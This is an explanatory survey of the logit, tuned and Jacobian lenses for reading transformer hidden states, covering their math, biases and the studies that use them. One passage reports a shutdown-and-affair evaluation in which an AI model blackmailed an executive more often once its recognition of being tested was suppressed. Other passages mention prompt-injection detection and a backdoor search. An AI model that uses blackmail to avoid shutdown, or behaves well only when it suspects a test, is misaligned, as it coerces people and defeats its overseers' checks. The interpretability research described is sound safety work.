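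The same tables identified two of the three strongest name-suppressing heads in GPT-2 medium. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which don't tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, but it was weaker.

The reading is least complete on the query side. When McDougall and colleagues limited the head's queries to the rows of W_U for tokens in the text, the mechanism accounted for 25% of the effect, or 61% after an adjustment. They also used Wang and colleagues' sentences to split what the name movers contribute to the query into a part along the name's row of W_U and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part had slightly more influence on where head 10.7 attended, so much of what the head responds to is missing from its token table.

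## Reading a hidden state with the output matrix

To see what the residual stream contains, researchers run the model on a real text, save a hidden state from partway through, and multiply it by W_U. Token tables can't show everything that earlier layers add to the stream.

### The logit lens

This method got its name from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT that had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The steps are:

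1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state h after one layer, at one position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization n, as if this were the last layer.
3. Multiply by W_U to get the logits, and apply softmax.
4. Sort the tokens and keep the top of the list.
5. Repeat for every layer and position.

As a formula, this is

LogitLens(h) = softmax(W_U n(h))

Step 2 is necessary because W_U was trained on the output of the final normalization, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) notes. Researchers usually display the results as a grid of layers and positions. According to *PatchLens* (2026), each cell typically shows the top token and one number, such as its probability or rank. After the last layer, the lens gives the model's ordinary output, so researchers can quickly check the code for errors by comparing that row with the model's actual predictions.

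nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and d = 1,600. The input was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Some of the readings were:

| End of the text so far | Top token at an earlier layer | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| "We train GPT-3" | "000" | a comma |
| "GPT-3, an" | "enormous", "massive" | "aut" |
| "GPT-3, an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" |
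| "model with 175" | "million" | "billion" |

Most of these guesses are wrong but sensible. "GPT-3000" looks like a product name, and "enormous" is a plausible description of GPT-3, although "massive" doesn't fit after "an". "Autoreceptor" is a real word from biology. In later layers, "oregressive" replaces "oreceptor", which correctly completes "autoregressive". After "175", the later layers replace "million" with a comma, so the final prediction is wrong too. The lens shows the model's prediction, whether or not it is right.

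Readings from the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, and by the middle of the model the eventual prediction usually ranked near the top. The readings almost never looked like the input, even after a single layer, which agrees with the large turn that Chang and Bergen measured in the first layer of GPT-2 large. But the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

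A low rank doesn't show that the model lacks the information, which may be at another position or in a form that W_U doesn't pick out. For example, in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the list only in the last few layers. The model must have kept a representation of the word somewhere before then, and the token did stay unusually high in the ranking at the position of the first "plasma". A high rank can also mislead, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* points out.

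### Why directions keep their meaning between layers

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the approximation behind the logit lens. For a hidden state h at any layer, the model's real logits are

z = W_U n(h + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens sets the second term in the parentheses to zero. The result is meaningful only if the direction that promotes "billion" at the last layer also represents "billion" at the layer of interest.

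The architecture doesn't guarantee that W_U can read hidden states from the middle layers. nostalgebraist imagines a model that rotates the vector at every layer before doing anything else. This model could compute the same function as GPT-2, but W_U would no longer match the coordinates of its middle layers. The rotation symmetry of the residual stream wouldn't fix the mismatch, because the coordinates would differ from layer to layer.

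Residual connections make such a model unlikely. A layer can only add to the stream. If it adds nothing, the coordinates stay the same, but to turn h into Rh it has to add Rh − h, which cancels part of the old vector as well as adding the new one. Rotating the toy model's vector for "cat" from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) would mean adding (−0.29, 0.71), and every other hidden state would need a different addition.

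Weight decay may also help explain why the readings change gradually, because it penalizes the squares of the weights and so favors many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 in a single layer has a penalty of 1² = 1, while spreading it evenly over four layers reduces the penalty to 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. Weight decay doesn't explain the sudden change in the first layer, which surprised nostalgebraist.

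The approximation improves from poor near the beginning of the model, where almost all the updates are missing, to good near the end, where few are missing. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, even after the researchers removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer.

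The missing updates might not average to zero, either. Suppose the toy model has no normalization, its hidden state is (−0.5, 0), and its remaining layers add (1, 1) for every input.

| | cat | dog | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Final logits from (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |

The lens ranks "cat" first, while the model predicts "sat". Since the later layers always make the same addition, the lens would underestimate the logit for "sat" by 4 on every text.

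### Failures and bias in other models

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it failed on GPT-Neo, a similar family of models from EleutherAI. A modified version that runs the last transformer layer before applying W_U helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, even this version gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

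The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token itself instead of a plausible continuation. This is a particular risk in models with tied embeddings, where the lens tends to rank the input token highly as long as that token's embedding makes up much of the residual stream.

Even where the readings look sensible, the lens can systematically favor some tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large set of texts, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's final output. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is the model's average and q the lens's:

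D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ pᵥ log₂(pᵥ / qᵥ)

The KL divergence between the model's average output and the logit lens's average output is zero if the two are identical. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, which means that for tokens drawn from the model's average output, the lens's average probability was typically too low by a factor of 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, although Pythia 12B is about 75 times larger.

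Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't interpret a sequence of logit lens readings as a belief that changes in response to evidence. A rational forecaster's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 in nearly every text, we can expect its probability to rise by the last layer. That rise may reflect the lens's error more than anything the model has computed about the particular text.

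### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these differences with a trained map at each layer ℓ:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

A is a d × d matrix and b is a vector of length d, and each layer has its own pair. The vector b represents the average of the missing updates. In the toy example, b = (1, 1) would correct the reading exactly. The matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into the ones W_U uses. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator.

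To train a translator, they leave the language model unchanged and minimize the average of

D(model's final output ‖ TunedLens(h))

over many positions. The target is the model's own probability distribution, not the token that actually comes next. If the model confidently makes a mistake, the lens should reproduce that mistake. This gives the translator no reason to learn facts about language that the model itself never learned, which can happen when researchers train a probe on correct answers.

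The translator is also much smaller than a new output matrix. For Qwen3.8-27B, each A has about 26 million entries, so all 64 layers together have 1.7 billion, compared with 81 billion for a separate output matrix at every layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new output matrix required more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

They started every A as the identity matrix, so training began at the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. The text came from the model's own validation data where available, and otherwise usually from the Pile, a public text collection. Training the translators for all layers of a model took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

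In tests on 16.4 million tokens, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity also varied less between models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits. The tuned lens had a far lower bias and gave plausible predictions well before layer 21.

A translator trained on one layer usually works on neighboring layers with only a small loss in accuracy. It can also work on a fine-tuned version of the same model. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and tested both on Vicuna. On general text, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna lens was. On a dataset of conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

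These measurements show that the tuned lens predicts the final output well, but it could do so using different information from the model. Belrose and colleagues tested this with an intervention method called causal basis extraction, and found that the directions that most influenced the lens also tended to influence the model.

### How recent studies use the lenses

Both lenses are older methods, but researchers still use them widely, often alongside other measurements. For example, *The Hard Decision Layer* uses the logit lens to look for the layer at which a model's answer becomes fixed.

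*MicroLens* (2026) looks for answers that a model has found before it writes out its reasoning. One prompt asks Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step and name the capital of the country where a landmark is located. At the question mark, the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onward, long before the model writes "Australia". The landmark is not in Canberra, so the reading can't just reflect the landmark's own city. This suggests that the model had already worked out the answer, but the reading alone can't show whether the model later used it.

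Researchers have also used the tuned lens beyond its original models. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with nearly the original recipe, in a study of whether models internally represent the linking fact in two-step questions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies both lenses to protein sequence models and trains the translators of wider models for longer, up to 750 steps. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the tuned lens's logits across layers as an intermediate between the full residual stream and the final logits, and compares how much information each contains.

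Several studies find better answers in the middle of a model than at its end. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts with incorrectly labeled examples. Measured with the tuned lens, the models' accuracy peaked at 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the logit lens before the attention heads and before the MLP in each layer to find where the model suppresses the correct answer to character-counting questions.

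### Early guesses or the lens's own averages

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At Pythia's first layer, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% of the time for the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first predict frequent tokens, then refine those predictions as they process more context.

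Content words also reached the top of the list later than function words. When the model's final prediction was a word like "the", the word first ranked top around layer 5, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In three-token answers such as "New York City", Pythia needed about 27 layers for the first token but only 20 and 12 for the next two.

The early predictions may come from the lens rather than the model, though. If a hidden state contained no usable information about the next token, a translator could do no better than give every token its average probability. Frequent tokens would then top every list, even if the model had made no prediction.

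*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the trained matrix A was nearly the identity. With b removed, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost the same readings. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came from b, which is the same for every text.

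To check for bias, Gupta and colleagues trained new lenses in which the most frequent token had a thousand times less influence on the updates. That token still dominated the early readings, which they take as evidence that the result reflects the information in the early hidden states.

Both findings can be right. A lens that depended only on b would give the same top token everywhere. Pythia's lens did not, so it was using at least some information from the input. But frequent tokens at the top may only show that a translator can extract little else from an early hidden state. Calling them the model's guesses assumes that the model represents those tokens at that layer, which the retrained lenses don't test.

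### Readings that anticipate the output

A different problem arises in the middle layers. A translator learns to predict the final output from h, so it may perform a step that the model itself performs only later.

For example, suppose the toy model's hidden state at some layer is (−1, 0), and later layers always turn it into (0, −1). The logits are (1, 0, −2) before this change and (0, 1, −2) after it, so the logit lens shows "cat" first and "dog" later. A tuned lens for the earlier layer minimizes its error by learning an A that sends (−1, 0) to (0, −1), so it shows "dog" at both layers, even though nothing in the earlier hidden state represented "dog" yet.

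A linear map can send up to d independent directions to any targets, so in a large model it can learn thousands of such associations at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, similarly explains the problem as a fitted map capturing everything that tends to follow from a concept, including what later layers have not yet computed.

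Gurnee and colleagues observed this on questions with an unstated intermediate step. In one example, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through. "Mars" appeared in some of its lists, but ranked below the predicted output.

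They then tested six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. For each lens, they recorded the concept's rank at the layer where it ranked highest. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall, and it found almost none of the concepts in two of the sets, about poetry and word associations. In those two sets, they took the readings at a line break or a period, where the next token gives little information about the intermediate concept. They also confirmed that the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's next token at every depth. The Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives instead of a trained map, found the most intermediate concepts but was the worst at predicting the next token through most of the network.

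A tuned lens can learn more than the model has computed at a given layer, because its translator is trained to match the model's final output. That output includes the work of all the later layers, and the translator can learn to imitate part of that work. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) repeats a defense of the tuned lens from Belrose and colleagues, which is that the lens can't learn more than the model has computed because the model's own output is the training target. This argument is sound only for the model as a whole.

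One result in the same paper complicates the objection. The paper tested language models on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. In early-to-middle layers, the tuned lens came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did, which a lens that only copied the output could not have done. These layers may hold a better prediction that later layers make worse, or the translator may smooth out errors in the output because it can't reproduce them exactly.

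#### When anticipating the output is acceptable

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a layer already contains the answer or only information from which a linear map can predict it. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate the layer at which a model narrows its prediction to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, such as A, B, C and D. To test the estimate without the lens, they took a hidden state from a question about whether a review was positive or negative and inserted it into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The answer was still a letter when they did this in early layers, but after a certain layer it became "positive" or "negative". That layer closely matched their estimate from the lens.

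Belrose and colleagues also used tuned lens readings to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the input. They took nine tasks and added a message telling Pythia 12B to print a wrong answer. A detector trained only on readings from normal prompts separated normal prompts from injected ones almost perfectly on five tasks. Logit lens readings were less reliable on most tasks. But a simpler method, based on hidden states from the middle layer, also succeeded on those five and did better than the tuned lens on two others, so detecting these injections doesn't require translating hidden states into tokens.

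"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also counts how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing. Questions that needed more layers tended to be ones the model had learned to answer later in training. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks.

### Choosing between the two lenses

The tuned lens is better for forecasting the model's output, for example to find out how early one can predict an answer or whether an input leads to unusual predictions. The logit lens is better for finding words that a hidden state already represents, especially intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Its readings are worth interpreting only in layers late enough for the token lists to make sense, and only after checking that the model doesn't just return its input tokens.

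If an answer appears at an earlier layer with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, this alone doesn't show that the model has computed it by that layer. The logit lens may be missing an answer stored in other coordinates, or the translator may be computing the answer itself. Setting b to zero in the tuned lens shows how much of its reading comes from a constant that doesn't depend on the text, but not how much comes from later computation that A has learned to approximate.

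## Correcting for changes between layers with average derivatives

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. It measures how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's final hidden states, and averages this effect over many texts. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

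### A derivative in place of a trained map

A Jacobian J is a matrix of derivatives. Here, its entry in row i and column k is the rate at which coordinate i of the final hidden state changes with coordinate k of an earlier hidden state. If we add a small vector ε to the earlier state, the final state changes by about Jε.

Attention carries information forward, so a hidden state at position t can also affect the final states at later positions. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The lens uses the average over all such pairs in many texts:

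J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

This gives one d × d matrix for each layer. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by the layer's matrix and then continues as with the logit lens:

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W_U n(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this formula is the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no added constant b, which could raise the scores of some tokens regardless of the activation.

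Suppose the remaining layers of the toy model rotate every vector 90 degrees counterclockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). J then has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and it maps the hidden state (0, −1) to (1, 0).

| | cat | dog | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, from (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Jacobian lens, from (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The logit lens ranks "dog" first, although the model is about to predict "sat". The Jacobian lens gives the model's actual logits because the later layers in this example apply the same linear map to every text. In a real model, J_ℓ is an average of many local approximations.

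Researchers can also apply J_ℓ to the output rows instead of the hidden state. The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row per token, and in the toy model these rows are (0, 1) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "dog" and (2, −2) for "sat". Their dot products with the hidden state (0, −1) are again −1, 0 and 2. These rows, called lens vectors, express each token in the earlier layer's coordinates, so researchers can use them to look for a token in a hidden state at that layer, or to add a token to one.

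Murphy and Brostow fold the final normalization into W_U before they multiply by J. A token's lens vector is then the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score across texts fastest, because the average of the derivatives is the derivative of the average. This calculation leaves out the normalization's division by σ(h), which differs from text to text.

### Why a single text is not enough

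A Jacobian calculated on just the text of interest would be more accurate there than the average Jacobian for small changes to the hidden state. But it would mix up what a direction generally represents with how the model uses it in that text.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model that has worked out "spider" will use it to look up a number, so a change along the "spider" direction may mostly affect the logit of "8". Suppose that one unit of this direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in each of ten texts. In each text, it also raises the logit of a different token by 3, such as "8" in the text about legs or "silk" in another. If we used only the text about legs, we would read the direction as "8". Averaged over the ten texts, the logit of "spider" rises by 0.5 and each of the others by only 0.3, so we would read the direction as "spider".

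Gurnee and colleagues average over a broad collection of texts to find concepts that the model could put into words in many situations, whether or not it is about to do so in the current one.

However, averaging removes only the steps that vary between texts. If the later layers made the same conversion in every text, J would contain it. In the toy example, we can't tell from the matrix whether (0, −1) already represented "sat" in other coordinates, or represented "dog" and the later layers always replace "dog" with "sat". The tuned lens has the same ambiguity. It can also use information that correlates with an output without affecting it, which a derivative ignores.

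### Estimating the matrix

No training is necessary, but the calculation involves many backward passes, the procedure that neural network software uses to compute derivatives:

1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and save the hidden states.
2. Choose coordinate i of the final hidden state and add up its values at all positions.
3. Use one backward pass to get the derivatives of this sum with respect to the hidden states at every layer and position.
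4. For each layer, average the derivatives over positions. This is row i of the text's matrix for that layer.
5. Repeat for all d coordinates, then average the matrices over 1,000 texts.

The sum in step 2 works because a hidden state can't affect earlier positions, so the derivatives at those positions are zero. For 128 tokens, summing makes the matrix 64.5 times as large as the average in the formula, but the final normalization removes this constant factor. A model with d = 5,120 needs 5,120 backward passes per text, which software can run in batches.

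The estimate does not seem to need that many texts. With only 10, the lens found more intermediate concepts than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and further texts brought modest gains. Gurnee and colleagues also tried using medians instead of means, looking only at effects on the same position or only at effects on later ones, and holding the attention weights fixed. These changes made little difference, though fixing the attention weights sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output. For Sonnet 4.5, they normally take derivatives of the hidden state before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise.

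The formula counts all pairs of positions equally, but according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the Jacobian's size comes from the effect of a position on itself and from a few positions with wide influence. The paper proposes keeping only the strongest pairs and treating the rest as noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also filters the Jacobians in its search for backdoors in fine-tuned models.

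The method needs more adjustment for models that run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) first took derivatives of the state after the last repetition, as one would in an ordinary transformer, but the readings were unusable on both looped models it tested. The paper then replaced the single lens with a family of lenses with different targets, and interventions along the new directions had the predicted effects.

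### Scores, decompositions and swaps

The simplest way to use the lens is to rank tokens by the dot product of each token's lens vector with a hidden state. To study one concept, a researcher can follow a single token's score across layers and positions.

A ranked list tends to contain near-duplicates, such as "limit", "Limit" and "limits". For an inventory of distinct concepts, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the hidden state by a sum of a few lens vectors:

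h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

The coefficients must not be negative, and k is usually at most 25. Without these limits, the choice of combination would be arbitrary, because there are more tokens than dimensions and many combinations can give the same vector. The set of vectors that these limited combinations can express is called the J-space. It isn't a linear subspace, since the sum of two such vectors may need up to 50 tokens.

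They find the combination with a greedy algorithm, which adds one vector at a time and adjusts the coefficients as it goes. With the toy lens vectors and the hidden state (2, −1), the scores are −1 for "cat", −2 for "dog" and 6 for "sat". The algorithm starts with "sat". The best multiple of its vector is 0.75, which leaves (0.5, 0.5). Of the three lens vectors, "cat" fits this remainder best, and using both gives an exact match:

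1 × (2, −2) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1)

The decomposition therefore includes "cat", although "cat" has a negative score. Scores and decompositions give different information, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both for the directions it studies.

To get the limit of 25, Gurnee and colleagues added lens vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would have. This happened at a median of about 25 vectors in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, and almost immediately in the first third of the model.

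Some of the top 25 tokens are related, so together they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, after the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the top tokens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list consisted of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two were in the top 25 in a given layer.

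The third use is to exchange two tokens. Suppose the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (3, 0.5, 2). Swapping the two coordinates gives (0.5, 3, 2), and the part of the state that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Real lens vectors are not perpendicular to each other, so researchers use a pseudo-inverse to calculate the two coordinates. If V is the matrix with the two lens vectors as its columns and V⁺ its pseudo-inverse, then

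c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". Neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

### What happens after a swap

To test the method more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the lens vector of the item it was going to name with that of another item in the same category that had not been among the ten most likely outputs. In 88% of trials, the new item became one of the five most likely.

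This is partly expected, because the lens vectors come from derivatives of the output and so should affect it. To test whether they matter more than other representations of the same concept, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

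A second test used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. Its concept vectors came from averaging the hidden state over several prompts that imply the same intermediate concept, and the lens part had 25 vectors.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five | Two-step answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
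| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector in the first test and about 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. For the last row, the researchers prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the lens coordinates. The remainder then had very little effect, which suggests that even its small original effect passed through those coordinates.

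In the first test, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. The lens part, with 6.5% of the variance, has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it considerably stronger than it is in the original vector. The test shows that the lens part points in a more effective direction than the remainder, but not that it has a larger effect when both are at their original sizes.

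The two-step questions are also better evidence that the model reasons with these directions, because the swapped concept is not the answer. However, the vector for "ant" might contain some "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model, so it doesn't seem to work by inserting the answer.

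However, swaps often fail. The researchers exchanged concepts such as "France" and "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and numbers in similar prompts. The expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the change. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but no number swaps did. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's lens vector had a small cosine with the hidden state. The model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens, or it may not use these directions to calculate with them.

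#### Readings that the model doesn't use

A token can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, each followed by a question, and swapped the language's lens vector with another language's at the question. After the swap, the model answered as if a Spanish passage were in French when asked to name its language or a famous author who wrote in that language, but it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks.

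The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model broke lines of text at the right width, it must have kept track of the line length somehow, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters the line contained, and swapping them changed its answer.

Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position across many middle layers lowered accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) see close functional parallels but also important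 differences, such as the lack of sustained recurrent activity in a transformer.

Researchers can also use the lens to form hypotheses about a model's behavior and then test them. In one evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Tokens such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. Removing the directions for these tokens, along with related directions, reduced the share of responses that called the situation a test from 71% to 3% and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Most of the altered runs still contained no blackmail, so recognizing the test was only one reason the model had refrained from it.

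### How much of a hidden state the lens expresses

The 6–7% figure describes concept vectors, each of which is the difference between a hidden state and an average. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) repeats it as a share of activation variance, but Gurnee and colleagues measured that share separately. For ordinary hidden states in the middle layers, the decomposition explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

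All these percentages measure what a short list of tokens can express, so they depend on how many tokens one allows. The lens vectors can span the whole residual stream, so a long enough combination could reproduce almost any hidden state, but the resulting list of thousands of tokens would be no use as an explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model. For each feature, they used kurtosis to check whether a few tokens had much higher scores than the rest. After they excluded features that simply predict the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed in any layer. Many of the features that failed represented syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

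A direction with a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. Suppose hidden states vary by about 0.1 along one axis and 10 along another, and J doubles the first coordinate but leaves the second unchanged. The lens gives more weight to the first axis, although it has only 0.01% of the variance. If the two spreads were swapped, the lens would still give more weight to the first axis, which would then have almost all the variance. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, use another two-dimensional example to prove that a direction's weight in the lens is independent of its variance.

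### Which directions survive the averaging

The average of several matrices may not resemble any of them. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models by looking at singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The average looked clearly different from the individual Jacobians.

To explain what the average retains, they consider a unit change to the hidden state along a direction v. The size of the lens's response is a product of three numbers:

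‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the change in the final hidden states, whatever its direction. The second, ρ_τ(v), lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the changes at successive later positions agree. The third, ρ_c(v), does the same across different texts. The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large, last over many positions, and are similar across texts.

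For example, suppose that a unit step along v changes the final state by (1, 0) in half of all texts and by (−1, 0) in the other half. The average size a(v) is 1, but the average change is (0, 0), so ρ_c(v) = 0. The lens can't detect this direction, even though it affects the output in every text. The lens would similarly miss a direction whose effect changes sign from one position to the next. Ostrow and colleagues expect the topic of a document to have a steady effect across positions, and the type of the current word to have a rapidly changing one. They propose variants of the lens that pick out the changing effects.

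A token's lens vector combines these directions. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions that J takes in, u₁, u₂ and so on the directions it sends them to, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on the factors by which it stretches them, then the lens vector for a token with output row w is

Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢᵀw) vᵢ

A direction contributes more to the vector if it survives the averaging and if its effect points toward the token's output row.

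Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, while it amplifies the output vectors of earlier neurons about as much as random directions. They took this as a sign that the model makes the lens directions widely available to its components. But in the formula, J includes the effect of the next MLP, so the lens vectors tend to point in directions that this MLP amplifies. At least part of the result probably follows from how the lens works.

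Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on a small transformer that learned to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model. They could predict which directions would be strongest in the transformer's lens. For large language models, the theory covers only part of the original formula, because it averages over later positions and leaves out a position's effect on itself. The same position is one of the places where *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found the Jacobian to be largest.

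#### Average slope and best fit

Yan and colleagues, whose work Ostrow and colleagues criticize, explain the lens as an approximate least-squares fit from hidden states to outputs. Their explanation relies on Stein's lemma, which implies that a function's average derivative equals the slope of its best linear fit if the inputs have a Gaussian distribution. Hidden states contain extreme outliers, so their distribution isn't Gaussian.

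The average derivative can differ from the slope of the best linear fit even when the input is a single number. Let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the later layers compute x³. Because x³ equals x at both values, the best linear fit has slope 1. The derivative, 3x², is 3 at both values, so the average derivative is 3. If x had a standard Gaussian distribution, the slope and the average derivative would both be 3.

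The tuned lens resembles the fitted slope because it is trained only on hidden states and outputs that occur together. The Jacobian lens measures what would happen if the hidden state changed slightly. For non-Gaussian hidden states, the two lenses can give different readings even with unlimited data.

### Where the correction makes a difference

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens by a small margin on two-step facts and word associations, and by a larger margin on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

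The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens depends on depth. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' vectors for the same token are almost perpendicular, but both lenses produce mostly noise. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens misses. The two then become more alike, and in the last few layers they both show the next token.

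A small reproduction on an open model shows a similar gap. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied both lenses to the 34-layer base model Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21, and the concept ranked first from layer 22 to 24. The comparison uses a single prompt, and the author knew its answer in advance.

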